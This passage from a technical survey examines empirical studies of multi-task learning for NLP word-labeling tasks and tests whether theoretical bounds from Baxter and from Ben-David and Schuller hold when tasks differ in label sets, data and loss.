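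The tasks shared only the first layer, a table that maps each of the 30,000 most common words to a word vector of 15, 50 or 100 numbers. Each task had its own layers above that. With 50 numbers per word, the table has 1.5 million parameters, while the layers for role labeling have a few tens of thousands. In Baxter's terms, this is the favorable case of a large feature map and small heads.

The percentage of words with a wrong role was:

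| Trained together with role labeling | 15 numbers per word | 50 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.54 | 17.33 | 18.40 |
| Parts of speech | 15.99 | 16.57 | 16.53 |
| Chunking | 16.42 | 16.39 | 16.48 |
| Names | 16.67 | 17.29 | 17.21 |
| Related words | 15.46 | 15.17 | 15.17 |
| Language model | 14.42 | 14.30 | 14.46 |
| Parts of speech, chunking, names | 16.33 | 16.36 | 16.27 |
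| Parts of speech, chunking, names, language model | 14.63 | 14.44 | 14.50 |

When the network learned role labeling alone, its error grew with the size of the word vectors. When it learned other tasks as well, vector size hardly affected the error, as one would expect if sharing keeps the generalization gap small. With 15 numbers per word, adding name recognition raised the error from 16.54 to 16.67, although Collobert and Weston wrote that every joint run beat role labeling alone.

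The language model helped far more than any labeled task, and adding three labeled tasks to it made the result slightly worse. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because Collobert and Weston first trained the language model alone for about a week and then started the joint runs from its word vectors.

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Collobert, Weston and colleagues separated the two effects. They learned word vectors from about 852 million words of unlabeled text and used them to initialize both the single-task and the joint networks. In the joint networks, the tasks shared the word vectors and the next layer. The scores below are percentages, with accuracy for part-of-speech tagging and F score for the other tasks.

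| Task | Labels | Alone, without unlabeled text | Alone, with unlabeled text | Joint, with unlabeled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 45 | 96.37 | 97.20 | 97.22 |
| Chunking | 42 | 90.33 | 93.63 | 94.10 |
| Names | 17 | 81.47 | 88.67 | 88.62 |
| Semantic roles | 186 | 70.99 | 74.15 | 74.29 |

Unlabeled text added 7.2 points on named entity recognition, while joint training with the other labeled tasks added nothing. Collobert and colleagues concluded that joint training gave "no (or only marginal) improvements". Only chunking improved noticeably, and a simpler method worked better there: adding part-of-speech tags as an input brought the score to 94.32 without joint training. Adding chunking tags as an input likewise raised semantic role labeling to 74.72.

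They also trained one network ten times from different random starting values. Its scores on names ranged from 89.35 to 89.86, so a difference of a few tenths of a point on that task could easily be due to chance.

### Similar tasks or suitable labels

By 2016 the usual network for labeling words was the bidirectional LSTM, or bi-LSTM. An LSTM processes a sentence word by word and keeps a summary of the words so far. A bi-LSTM does this in both directions, so its features for each word reflect the whole sentence.

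Søgaard and Goldberg (2016), in *Deep multi-task learning with low level tasks supervised at lower layers*, trained a three-layer network and varied which layer predicted parts of speech. They reasoned that chunking and CCG supertagging build on parts of speech, so a network should predict parts of speech at a lower layer.

| Main task | Alone | Part-of-speech head on the outer layer | Part-of-speech head on the inner layer |
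|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 95.28 | 95.30 | 95.56 |
| CCG supertagging | 91.04 | 92.94 | 93.26 |

The gain on CCG supertagging is large, even though it has many more labels than part-of-speech tagging. But all the sentences came from one newspaper corpus, and both tasks used the same sections of it for training, with different labels.

In another experiment, Søgaard and Goldberg took chunking labels only from newspapers and part-of-speech labels from the kind of text they tested the chunker on. With the part-of-speech head on the inner layer, the chunking score rose from 90.09 to 91.53 on magazines and from 88.98 to 89.48 on broadcasts. Baxter's theorems don't cover this gain, since they assume that a task's test examples come from the same distribution as its training examples.

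Joint training with part-of-speech tagging did not improve the recognition of names, multiword expressions such as "cope with", or supersenses (broad classes of meaning such as "person" or "communication"). Søgaard and Goldberg took this to suggest that joint training works only when tasks are "sufficiently similar", for example if they all concern grammar.

They also ran an experiment that comes close to measuring what the theory bounds. A class of functions that can fit random labels can have a large generalization gap, so they replaced the chunking labels with random ones and measured how well the network fitted them. With 22 labels, guessing is right on about 4.5 percent of the words. The single-task network was right 1.30 times as often as guessing. The joint network was right 1.03 times as often as guessing with the part-of-speech head on the outer layer, and 0.99 times as often with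 it on the inner layer. So sharing limited what the network could fit. Such a limit helps only if the network can still fit the real labels, and on names and supersenses the joint network did no better than the single-task one.

In *When is multitask learning effective?*, Martínez Alonso and Plank (2017) looked for an answer in the tasks' labels. They trained each of five tasks that concern meaning with one or two simpler auxiliary tasks, chosen from part-of-speech tagging, chunking, labeling grammatical relations, and predicting how common each word is. For each main task, they compared 22 joint systems with a single-task network.

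| Main task | Labels | F alone | Change with the best joint system | Joint systems that beat the single-task network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames (the situation a word evokes) | 707 | 38.93 | −8.13 | 0 of 22 |
| Supersenses | 83 | 62.36 | −0.13 | 0 of 22 |
| Semantic traits | 11 | 70.42 | +1.24 | 13 of 22 |
| Names | 9 | 90.60 | −0.58 | 0 of 22 |
| Opinions | 9 | 28.26 | +0.96 | 2 of 22 |

Only the gain on semantic traits was statistically significant. The table overstates the benefit of joint training because it shows the best of 22 systems, yet three tasks still never gained. The worst negative transfer came from combining frames with part-of-speech tagging on newspaper text, which cut the score by 28 points, to about 11, a drop too large to be measurement noise.

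Supersenses and semantic traits use the same 20,000 sentences and differ only in their labels, because Martínez Alonso and Plank made the traits by merging supersenses into coarser classes. Joint training helped on the traits, which have 11 labels, but not on the supersenses, which have 83. They concluded that joint training works better with short label lists whose labels occur with fairly similar frequency, and rejected the view that it suits grammar and fails on meaning. Their explanation is incomplete, because name recognition has only nine labels and still did worse with joint training.

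When Martínez Alonso and Plank used only part of the main task's data, joint training still didn't help the three tasks that lost in the table, although Baxter's bounds would suggest that sharing helps most when examples are scarce. They found that the auxiliary task "swamps" the training of the main one. A bound on the gap doesn't prevent this, because a network that mostly learns the auxiliary task may fit the main task badly even on its training examples.

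### Ten tasks and ninety pairs

These studies each used a few main tasks and a few helper tasks. Bingel and Søgaard tried every combination of ten tasks that each assign a label to every word.

| Task | Training sentences | Labels | Label entropy | F alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCG supertagging | 39,604 | 1,285 | 3.28 | 86.1 |
| Supersenses, mixed texts | 15,465 | 73 | 2.19 | 70.8 |
| Sentence compression | 9,600 | 2 | 0.47 | 51.9 |
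| Chunking | 8,936 | 22 | 1.84 | 93.9 |
| Words that evoke a frame | 3,711 | 2 | 0.51 | 58.0 |
| Multiword expressions | 3,312 | 3 | 0.53 | 43.3 |
| Multiword expressions with supersenses | 3,312 | 118 | 2.43 | 61.5 |
| Key phrases in scientific papers | 2,398 | 2 | 0.61 | 64.5 |
| Hyperlinks | 2,000 | 2 | 0.47 | 39.3 |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 1,002 | 12 | 2.27 | 82.6 |

Label entropy is 0 if every word has the same label, and it grows as the labels become more numerous and more evenly spread. CCG supertagging has over 100 times as many labels as part-of-speech tagging, but its entropy is only 1.4 times as high, because most of its labels are rare. Hyperlink detection is the task of predicting which words the writer of a web page turned into links.

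The network was small, with a single shared bi-LSTM layer of 100 dimensions. The tasks also shared the word vectors. At each training step, the program picked one of the two tasks at random and trained the network on 32 sentences from it. Single-task networks trained for 25,000 steps and joint networks for 50,000, so that each task got about as much training either way.

Bingel and Søgaard used the same hyperparameters throughout, because other researchers did so and because it made the gains easier to predict. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the size of a layer.

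Bingel and Søgaard trained ten language tasks in pairs, with each task in a pair serving as the main one in turn. Joint training improved the main task in 40 of the 90 cases. Chunking and supersense tagging helped other tasks most, while the hyperlink task did not significantly improve any. The multiword expression and hyperlink tasks gained most from other tasks. These two had the lowest scores when trained alone, and Bingel and Søgaard reported gains as a percentage of the single-task score, so a one-point gain counts more than twice as much for them as for chunking.

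Training part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging together improved both, even though the first used tweets with 12 labels and the second used newspaper text with 1,285. Training sentence compression and multiword expression identification together also improved both. Tasks can therefore gain from joint training even when their labels and text both differ.

### Predicting which pairs gain

Bingel and Søgaard then asked whether one could predict a gain without training the joint network. They described each task by 14 numbers. Seven came from the dataset, including its size, number of labels and label entropy. The other seven came from the single-task network's learning curve, the record of its loss during training. Five of these were gradients, the rates at which the loss was changing at five points, and two came from a curve fitted to the losses. For each pair of main and auxiliary tasks,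 they used both tasks' numbers and the ratios between them, 42 in all.

Bingel and Søgaard used a logistic regression to predict from these numbers whether the main task would gain. This simple model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability. They trained it on four fifths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and averaged the test results over 100 random splits.

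| Features | Accuracy | F for predicting gains |
|---|---|---|
| None (the same guess every time) | 55.5 | 61.5 |
| Dataset features only, best result | 66.5 | 54.2 |
| All 42 | 74.9 | 66.9 |
| Best combination | 78.5 | 71.3 |

The accuracy in the top row comes from always predicting "no gain", which is right in 50 of 90 cases. The F score in that row, 61.5, comes from always predicting "gain". The dataset features alone improved on this accuracy but not on this F score, so they were poor at identifying the cases with a gain.

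The learning curves best predicted whether joint training would help. Gains were more likely when the main task's curve had flattened by 20 to 30 percent of the way through training while the auxiliary task's curve was still falling steeply. Bingel and Søgaard speculated that the auxiliary task helps a network that has got stuck early in a poor solution. The theorems describe a different mechanism, in which sharing reduces the number of examples needed by leaving the learner fewer functions to choose from. Freeing a stuck network lowers the training error, which Baxter's bounds treat as a given quantity.

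High label entropy in the auxiliary task also predicted gains, which fits Martínez Alonso and Plank's preference for evenly spread labels. But gains were more likely if the main task had many labels, the opposite of what Martínez Alonso and Plank had found. The difference in size between the two datasets did little to predict gains.

Another weak predictor was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Bingel and Søgaard found this surprising, since people often think of joint training as a way to transfer knowledge from one dataset to another. But their divergence compares the words in a task's training text with those in the same task's test text. None of the 42 features, including the ratio of the two tasks' divergences, measures how similar the tasks' texts or labels are, so the study did not test whether similarity of the kind Ben-David and Schuller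 defined would predict gains.

The 78.5 percent is probably too optimistic because it comes from the best of several combinations of features, chosen on the same 90 cases. The figure for all 42 features, 74.9 percent, doesn't have this problem, but with so few cases, chance can move it by four or five points. Each task also appears in 18 of the cases, so the regression could learn from some cases that the hyperlink task rarely helps and apply this to others. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would predict gains for an eleventh task.

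Bingel and Søgaard noted that their results apply only when the multi-task network keeps the hyperparameters of a single-task network, and they planned to tune the two kinds of network separately in future work. They tested one small architecture, and only with pairs of tasks. They reported no repeated runs with different random starting values, so some of the 40 gains may be due to chance.

### The remark about theory

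In the introduction to their paper, Bingel and Søgaard explain why the experiments were necessary. They say theory guarantees that joint training works under various conditions, such as when tasks "share optimal hypothesis classes" (citing Baxter) or come from "related sample generating distributions" (citing Ben-David and Borbely). But in NLP, they write, joint training "typically involves very heterogeneous tasks". Despite some great improvements, results are often mixed, "and theoretical guarantees no longer apply". They conclude that it is still an open question which relations between tasks guarantee gains in NLP or make them likely.

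In this passage, a guarantee means that joint training "works", which in the paper means that it beats single-task training. The 40 gains and 50 failures are evidence about whether it does, but not about Baxter's bounds on the gap between training and test error, because the paper doesn't compare those errors.

Later in the paper, Bingel and Søgaard rely on the same theory. They recommend hard parameter sharing partly because it is known, "theoretically (Baxter, 2000)" as well as in practice, to be an efficient regularizer, meaning that it keeps a model from fitting noise. So they seem to have accepted Baxter's result as a statement about the gap, even for language tasks.

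### Luck and tuning

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, showed how much results depend on details that the earlier studies had mostly held fixed. They trained pairs of networks that were identical except for the random numbers used in training. When the task was to mark every mention of a person, place or similar entity, the two networks' scores differed by a median of 0.72 points and by as much as 8.23. For chunking, the median difference was 0.17 points, larger than some of the reported gains from joint training.

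Reimers and Gurevych drew 196 random configurations of a bi-LSTM to average out such luck. They trained each configuration on each of five main tasks, first alone and then paired with each of the other four. The table gives the share of configurations in which each setup beat the other four setups.

| Main task | Best when alone | Most successful partner | Best with that partner | Median change with that partner |
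|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 36.7% | Chunking | 57.7% | +0.08 |
| Chunking | 25.5% | Parts of speech | 74.0% | +0.22 |
| Names | 65.8% | Entities | 17.9% | −0.38 |
| Entities | 46.4% | Names | 51.5% | +0.09 |
| Events | 4.1% | Parts of speech | 44.4% | +0.64 |

Judging by the medians, the auxiliary task helped in 7 of the 20 combinations, and four of these had event detection as the main task. Chunking and part-of-speech tagging helped each other, as Søgaard and Goldberg's view would predict. Name recognition and entity detection are at least as similar, since both involve finding people and places in text, yet adding entity detection made name recognition worse. Reimers and Gurevych still concluded that joint training is useful only for linguistically similar tasks. If they are right, similarity is necessary but does not guarantee that joint training will help.

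Part-of-speech tagging is the task for which the bounds suggest a large gain, because Reimers and Gurevych had cut its training set to 500 sentences, while the chunking data had 8,926. The median gain was 0.08 points.

Joint training also made the outcome less predictable. Part-of-speech tagging scores varied twice as much between configurations when the network was also trained on chunking. Some joint networks were clearly better than any single-task network, and some were very poor. A study with one fixed configuration, like Bingel and Søgaard's, could happen to test either kind.

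Reimers and Gurevych also tested placing the heads on different layers, with 188 configurations. On average over four combinations of tasks, this was best in 49 percent of cases, against 37 percent for heads on the same layer and 14 percent for single-task training. It also worked with chunking on the inner layer and part-of-speech tagging on the outer one, the reverse of Søgaard and Goldberg's order. Reimers and Gurevych therefore credited the private layers that this arrangement gives one of the tasks. In Baxter's bound, private layers count as a larger head. They need more examples per task, but they let the network fit tasks that don't suit the same shared features.

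### Eleven tasks at once

Nearly all of this work combined two or three tasks, but in Baxter's bounds the number of examples needed per task falls as the number of tasks grows. Changpinyo, Hu and Sha (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning for Sequence Tagging*, trained up to 11 tasks together, most of which had appeared in the earlier studies. They ran every setup three times and counted a difference between two setups only if it exceeded 1.5 times the sum of their standard deviations across runs.

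When Changpinyo and colleagues trained tasks in pairs with separate heads, the auxiliary task clearly helped in 30 of the 110 cases, clearly harmed in 23, and made no clear difference in the other 57. The share of gains is lower than Bingel and Søgaard's 40 out of 90 because Changpinyo and colleagues filtered out small differences. In both studies, chunking was a good auxiliary task, hyperlinks helped no other task, and multiword expressions and hyperlinks gained from many partners.

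With all 11 tasks in one network, the F scores were:

| Task | Training sentences | Labels | Alone | All eleven | Change | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence compression | 880 | 2 | 72.71 | 74.54 | +1.83 | no |
| Hyperlinks | 2,000 | 2 | 46.73 | 51.41 | +4.68 | yes |
| Multiword expressions | 2,723 | 3 | 53.07 | 61.43 | +8.36 | yes |
| Supersenses, web reviews | 2,723 | 212 | 66.81 | 68.10 | +1.29 | yes |
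| Words that evoke a frame | 3,711 | 2 | 62.04 | 59.71 | −2.33 | no |
| Chunking | 8,936 | 42 | 93.49 | 93.44 | −0.05 | no |
| Parts of speech, short list | 12,543 | 17 | 95.40 | 95.04 | −0.36 | yes |
| Parts of speech, long list | 12,543 | 50 | 95.04 | 94.31 | −0.73 | yes |
| Supersenses, mixed texts | 13,851 | 75 | 72.77 | 71.53 | −1.24 | yes |
| Semantic traits | 13,851 | 11 | 74.02 | 74.26 | +0.24 | yes |
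| Names | 14,041 | 17 | 88.24 | 86.38 | −1.86 | yes |

Four tasks clearly improved and four clearly got worse. Changpinyo and colleagues tested this network and two variants in which the tasks also shared the output layers. Across all three, training on all the tasks together beat training on them alone or in pairs in about half the cases.

Joint training raised the average score over the 11 tasks from 74.6 to 75.5. That gain would justify joint training for someone who cared only about the average, but not for someone who needed a good name recognizer. Baxter's theorem for a fixed set of tasks also covers only the average.

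The four tasks with the fewest sentences all gained, while four of the five with more than 12,000 sentences lost, as the bounds suggest. The training procedure may also have contributed. Every batch contained equal numbers of examples from each task, so the network did not always see all of the larger datasets in each pass, and training stopped according to the average score over all tasks. Supersenses and semantic traits again use the same sentences, and as in Martínez Alonso and Plank's results, the task with the long label list lost and the one with the short list gained slightly.

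Sentence compression harmed other tasks the most. It clearly harmed seven of the other ten tasks when paired with each in turn, and leaving it out of the full set clearly improved five. Yet compression itself did better when trained with all ten others than alone, although no single partner had clearly helped it. Changpinyo and colleagues could only guess why.

They also tried training each task only with the partners that had clearly helped it in pairwise training. With separate heads, six tasks clearly gained and none lost. *Multi-task Learning of Pairwise Sequence Classification Tasks Over Disparate Label Spaces* (2018) reports a similar result for tasks that classify pairs of texts. A combination of auxiliary tasks usually worked best, and the best combinations often included large datasets not directly related to the main task. In both studies the researchers found good partners by training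 with them and comparing the scores, much as Caruana had advised in 1997.

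## Which assumptions fail when label sets and structure differ

Varied language tasks break most of the assumptions behind Baxter's theorems and Ben-David and Schuller's theorem, but the consequences are not always serious. They depend on which guarantee needs the broken assumption: the upper bound on the average generalization gap, a small error on each task, or a benefit over single-task learning.

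### One label list and one loss

Baxter's model assumes that all tasks share one input space, one output space and one loss. Bingel and Søgaard's tasks do share an input space, because they all take English sentences, and the theorem allows tweets and newspaper text to follow different distributions. But their outputs include parts of speech, CCG types and keep-or-delete decisions, which do not form a single label set, so the assumption of a shared output space fails. Ruder notes that many older approaches assume a single kind of output. A typical example is a set of handwritten digits split into ten yes/no tasks.

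A crude repair is to merge the label lists. Part-of-speech tagging, CCG supertagging and sentence compression together have 1,299 labels. If every head can predict any of them, Theorem 4 applies unchanged. But with 100 features, the compression head then grows from 202 parameters to 131,199, nearly all of them for labels that compression never uses.

A better repair gives each task its own class of heads. In the finite case, let the learner choose among q feature maps, and let task i have pᵢ possible heads. The number of combinations is then q · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ instead of q · pⁿ, and the same two steps as before, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, put the average gap below

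√[ ( L + ( ln q + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) / 2m ]

where L is the average of ln p₁, …, ln pₙ. Nothing else in the derivation changes. Each task may even have its own loss, as long as its values lie between 0 and 1. Baxter's proof for infinite classes allows the same repair, because it only ever swaps examples within a task and so never has to compare a CCG type with a part of speech. Zhang and colleagues set up their theory in this way from the start, with a separate output space, function class and loss for each task.

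The gap bound still holds when tasks have different label sets, but it is less useful because no task shares its head. Counted in parameters, Baxter's k + W/n becomes the average head size plus W/n. With k = 100, the heads for compression, part-of-speech tagging and CCG supertagging have 202, 1,212 and 129,785 parameters. The average is 43,733, and CCG supertagging accounts for 99 percent of the head parameters.

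The harm from this depends on the size of the shared map. If each direction of Bingel and Søgaard's bi-LSTM supplies 50 of its 100 dimensions, the layer has 60,400 parameters. The tasks also share 100-dimensional word vectors, so a vocabulary of 40,000 words would add 4 million parameters. The table gives the number of parameters that must be learned from each task's examples, with and without the word vectors.

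| Training | Shared map is the bi-LSTM only | Shared map includes the word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 60,602 | 4,060,602 |
| Parts of speech alone | 61,612 | 4,061,612 |
| CCG types alone | 190,185 | 4,190,185 |
| All three together, per task | 63,866 | 1,397,200 |

With the word vectors, joint training cuts the number of examples needed to about a third for every task. Without them, it still lowers the number for CCG supertagging but raises it for compression and part-of-speech tagging. Under Lemma 5, joint training never raises the number needed per task, but when the heads differ in size, this holds only relative to the task with the largest head.

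Bingel and Søgaard started from pretrained word vectors but kept updating them during training, so the right-hand column fits their network better. The left-hand column fits a network that keeps its word vectors fixed.

### A transformation that leaves the labels alone

Ben-David and Schuller's theorem needs much more than a common label list. F-related tasks, which differ only by a transformation of the inputs, must also have the same share of each label, and this follows from the definition. If f turns one task into the other, every set T of labeled examples satisfies

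P₁(T) = P₂( { (f(x), y) : (x, y) in T } )

Let T be the set of all possible inputs, each paired with the label "yes". The left side is then the share of "yes" labels in the first task. On the right, f transforms the inputs. Because F is a group, f has an inverse and therefore reaches every input, so the transformed set is still every input paired with "yes". Its probability is the share of "yes" labels in the second task, so the two shares must be equal.

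The argument holds for every transformation f, so enlarging the set F cannot make tasks with unequal label shares related. *A Foliated View of Transfer Learning* stresses that relatedness depends on the chosen set of transformations, but that choice only affects which tasks with equal label shares count as related.

If the example is a whole sentence, y is a row of labels, and each possible row must be as common in one task as in the other. This is even stricter than the word-level condition, because the tasks must match in their distribution of sentence lengths as well as in the share of words that carry each label.

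Ben-David and Schuller's theorem covers only yes/no labels. Applying their definition to longer lists goes beyond what they proved, but the formula and the argument about label shares make sense for any set of labels. Even if the two tasks may rename their labels, so that "keep" in one stands for "link" in the other, renaming doesn't change label entropy. Two F-related tasks must therefore have the same label entropy.

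Bingel and Søgaard list the label entropy of all ten tasks, which form 45 pairs. In 39 pairs the two tasks have different numbers of labels, which already rules them out. The other six pairs come from the four tasks with two labels:

| Task | Label entropy | Share of the rarer label, if the entropy is in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence compression | 0.47 | 10% |
| Hyperlinks | 0.47 | 10% |
| Words that evoke a frame | 0.51 | 11% |
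| Key phrases | 0.61 | 15% |

Only sentence compression and hyperlink prediction have label shares that match to two decimals. Differences in label shares rule out the other 44 pairs, including part-of-speech tagging with CCG supertagging, which helped each other in the experiments.

For the surviving pair, equal entropy is necessary but far from sufficient. A transformation would also have to exist that turns web-page sentences into news sentences, with the same frequencies, and maps the linked words exactly onto the words an editor would keep, or exactly onto those the editor would delete. Nobody has proposed such a transformation, and a learner could not use it without knowing a set F that contains it.

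The guarantee still holds in a weaker form when tasks are only nearly F-related. If each group's best error on one task is within γ of its best error on the other, the bound gets worse by 2γ. Differences in label shares set a minimum for γ. The function that answers "no" to every input forms a group by itself, because no transformation of the inputs changes it, and its error on a task is the share of "yes" labels. Taking the rarer label as "yes", that error is 0.10 for compression and 0.15 for key phrases, so γ is at least 0.05 and the penalty is at least 0.10. That penalty is at least as large as the error on compression from always answering "no", which requires no training. These figures assume the entropies are in bits. If they are in natural units, the shares are 18 and 30 percent and the penalty is at least 0.24.

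The definition also excludes some pairs of tasks that most people would call closely related. In Martínez Alonso and Plank's data, the semantic traits are supersenses merged into coarser classes, so a word's supersense determines its trait. Both tasks also use the same sentences. They still cannot be F-related, because there are 11 trait labels and 83 supersense labels.

A natural response is to let the transformation act on labels as well. *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems* (2024) defines such a relation, called simulation. In one of its examples, one problem has labels a and b, and the other has labels a, b and c. Replacing c with b converts a solution to either problem into an equally good solution to the other, so problems with different label sets can count as the same. But corresponding predictions must also have equal losses, which excludes the usual relation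 between coarse and fine labels. For example, a tagger that mistakes an intransitive verb for a transitive one makes an error in CCG supertagging but not in part-of-speech tagging.

In *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation*, Fosse (2025) proposes a one-way relation, inclusion, which suits such cases better. Fosse estimates how far one task includes another, tests the estimate on synthetic data, and uses it to recover the classic NLP pipeline, in which software runs simple analyses before those that build on them. An estimate of inclusion could help people choose which tasks to combine. But it doesn't by itself provide what made F-relatedness valuable, a bound on the number of examples that joint training needs.

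Ruder reached a similar judgment about scope in 2017, without the argument about label shares. Discussing how to choose auxiliary tasks, he writes that F-relatedness allows reasoning about different sensors that collect data for one classification problem, such as cameras with different angles and lighting, but is "not applicable to tasks that do not deal with the same problem". Ben-David and Schuller themselves describe the framework in their abstract as capturing "a sub-domain" of the situations in which people use multi-task learning.

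Without F-relatedness, the guarantee for each task and the provable benefit over single-task learning no longer follow. The gap bound does not use this assumption.

### Words, sentences and scores

All of these theorems assume that a task's examples are independent draws, but the words of a sentence are not independent. If a tagger misreads "sank" as a noun, it will probably mislabel the neighboring words too. Suppose the 1,002 tweets in the part-of-speech data have 15 words each. If each word counts as an example, the task has about 15,000 examples, and the bound on the gap looks almost four times smaller than if each tweet counts as one. But Hoeffding's inequality does not justify the smaller bound when errors on words cluster.

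If each example is a sentence, as in the first section, the loss can be the share of its words that the model labels wrongly. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so the gap bound holds with m as the number of sentences. Even then, the examples are only approximately independent, because neighboring sentences often come from the same article. Two of the ten tasks, multiword expressions with and without supersenses, also use the same 3,312 sentences, so their examples are not independent across the two tasks. One can merge them into a single task whose loss is the average of the two, but this leaves nine tasks instead of ten.

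Baxter's theorem also assumes a bounded loss. Networks for labeling words usually minimize the log loss, −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit. It is 9.2 at a probability of 0.0001 and keeps growing as the probability shrinks. The theorem's bound covers every function in the family, however the learner picked it, so one can train on the log loss and then apply the theorem to the share of wrong labels.

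A sentence's loss can be defined as the fraction of its labels that are wrong, or as 0 if every label is right and 1 otherwise. A model that labels 95 percent of words correctly, with independent errors, gets only 36 percent of 20-word sentences entirely right. Its average loss is 0.05 by the first definition and 0.64 by the second. The gap bound holds for both, but a benefit under one definition is not necessarily a benefit under the other.

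The scores that NLP researchers report fit the theory less well than either loss. An F score combines counts from the whole test set, so it isn't an average of losses on single examples, and no theorem about average losses bounds it directly. The difference is large for rare labels. If 10 percent of words are links, a tagger that never predicts a link has an error of only 0.10, but its F score for links is 0. Bingel and Søgaard used F scores to measure their 40 gains and 50 failures, so none of the theorems directly bounds what they measured, even for a single task.

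### One feature map that suits every task

Baxter's theory bounds the gap between training error and true error, but the true error itself is small only if some class in the family contains a good function for each task. With hard parameter sharing, one feature map must therefore work for every task's head.

This condition concerns the features that tasks need, which their label sets don't determine, so tasks with different label sets can still satisfy it. CCG types and parts of speech could both depend on the same features of a sentence, and the experiments suggest that to some extent they do. Tasks with identical label sets can also need entirely different features, like the two yes/no tasks that each copy a different bit.

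Baxter's count can reflect partial overlap between tasks. Suppose ten tasks each need a feature map with 10,000 parameters and 10 features, and a share s of each map is common to all tasks while the rest is task-specific. A single map that suits all ten must contain the common part once and all ten task-specific parts, so it has s + 10(1 − s) times as many parameters and features as one task's map. Each head receives all of these features.

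| Share of the map in common | Features in the shared map | Parameters in the shared map | Examples per task, k + W/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| 90% | 19 | 19,000 | 1,919 |
| Half | 55 | 55,000 | 5,555 |
| None | 100 | 100,000 | 10,100 |
| Each task alone | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

The last column omits constants and the dependence on the permitted gap, as elsewhere. The saving shrinks steadily as the overlap falls, and with no overlap, joint training is slightly worse than training alone. This doesn't contradict Lemma 5, because the lemma compares joint and separate training with the same family of maps, while a separate learner can use a smaller map.

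These figures also favor joint training because they assume that the shared map is large enough. If it stays at the size that suited one task, ten tasks compete for its features, and the training error rises. The bound on the gap between training and true error is then low, because the map is small, but the true error gets worse. Bingel and Søgaard, for example, kept the shared layer at 100 dimensions whether the network learned one task or two. They note that separate heads give each task some "wiggle room", but that such networks can express very little, citing Søgaard and Goldberg's experiment with random labels.

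Ruder writes that hard parameter sharing "quickly breaks down" if tasks are not closely related or need different levels of reasoning, and he recommends networks that learn what to share. In the theory, such a network searches a larger family of functions. Its training error can be lower, but the upper bound on the gap between training error and true error is higher, because the network must also learn what to share from the data.

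When label sets and structure differ, multi-task learning loses its benefit over single-task learning and any promise of a small error on each task. One can detect this loss only by training.

### An environment to draw tasks from

Baxter's main theorem, about tasks that the learner hasn't seen, assumes that the training tasks are independent random draws from an environment. For faces, one could draw a task by picking a person at random and making the task to recognize that person. Bingel and Søgaard chose ten word-labeling tasks with one dataset each, and it is hard to name a distribution that these ten are a random sample from. The phrase "NLP tasks" doesn't specify one, because it refers to a list that researchers keep extending, with no probabilities attached.

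One could try to meet the condition formally by defining the environment as exactly these ten tasks, each with probability one tenth. But ten independent draws would then produce ten different tasks only about once in 2,800 attempts. More importantly, any "new task" from this environment would be one of the same ten, so a guarantee about new tasks would not cover an eleventh.

Even if the ten tasks were random draws from a wide environment of language tasks, Theorem 2 would require at least 64/ε² of them, whatever the family. With ten tasks, ε would have to be at least 2.5, which makes the guarantee vacuous because no loss exceeds 1. The theorem's constants are loose, but a direct calculation also gives a weak guarantee. Suppose we chose a single feature map before seeing the tasks and knew exactly how well it could do on each of the ten. Hoeffding's inequality would guarantee, with 95 percent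 confidence, only that its average loss on the whole environment is at most 0.39 higher than its average on the ten. The margin would be larger if we used those tasks to choose the map.

Ruder writes that most approaches in the history of multi-task learning assume tasks from the same distribution, and that this "does not always hold". When it fails, Theorem 4 still applies to a fixed set of tasks, because it makes no use of an environment. The guarantee therefore still holds for one network trained on ten known tasks, but there is no guarantee for reusing its features on an eleventh.

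### Unequal samples, averages and imperfect training

Baxter's assumption of equal sample sizes, which Zhang and colleagues share, doesn't fit the ten language datasets, which range from 1,002 sentences to 39,604. In the finite case this is easy to repair. If task i has mᵢ examples and every task counts equally in the average, Hoeffding's inequality leads to the same bound, with m replaced by the harmonic mean of the sample sizes:

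m = n / ( 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/mₙ )

The bound depends on the harmonic mean of the dataset sizes, which small datasets pull down. The ten datasets have 8,934 sentences on average, but their harmonic mean is 3,232, so the bound is the same as it would be for ten datasets of about 3,200 sentences each. Without the tweet dataset, the harmonic mean of the remaining nine would be 4,293. Adding a small dataset to a joint network therefore adds little data and raises the upper bound on the average error.

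Alternatively, one can weight every sentence equally. The effective m is then the full 8,934, which lowers the ceiling. But the ceiling then applies to an average that is 44 percent CCG supertagging and 1 percent part-of-speech tagging, and few people would want to measure success on ten tasks that way.

Bingel and Søgaard's training procedure gives the two tasks equal weight, since each step draws either task with equal probability. In 25,000 batches of 32 sentences, a network trains on each tweet about 800 times and each CCG sentence about 20 times. They suggest that later work could draw the main task more often. In the theory, this changes the weights in the average, and the same calculation still applies.

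Averaging error across tasks causes another problem when the tasks differ in kind. An error of 0.10 would be a strong result for choosing among 1,285 CCG types, but if a tenth of the words are hyperlinks, a network can get the same error on hyperlinks by predicting that no word is a link. Suppose separate networks have errors of 0.14 on CCG types and 0.08 on hyperlinks, and the joint network has errors of 0.11 and 0.10. The average error has fallen from 0.11 to 0.105, but the joint network may no longer find any hyperlinks. Baxter's bound for a fixed set of tasks limits the gap between the training and true values of this average.

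Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that covers each task and allows different label sets, but its improvement over separate training comes from statistical dependence between the gaps of different tasks. They define a task's gap by the worst function available for that task, so the gap depends only on that task's own examples. Language tasks usually have independently drawn datasets, in which case the gaps are independent and the measure of dependence is zero. The bound still holds, but without this source of improvement.

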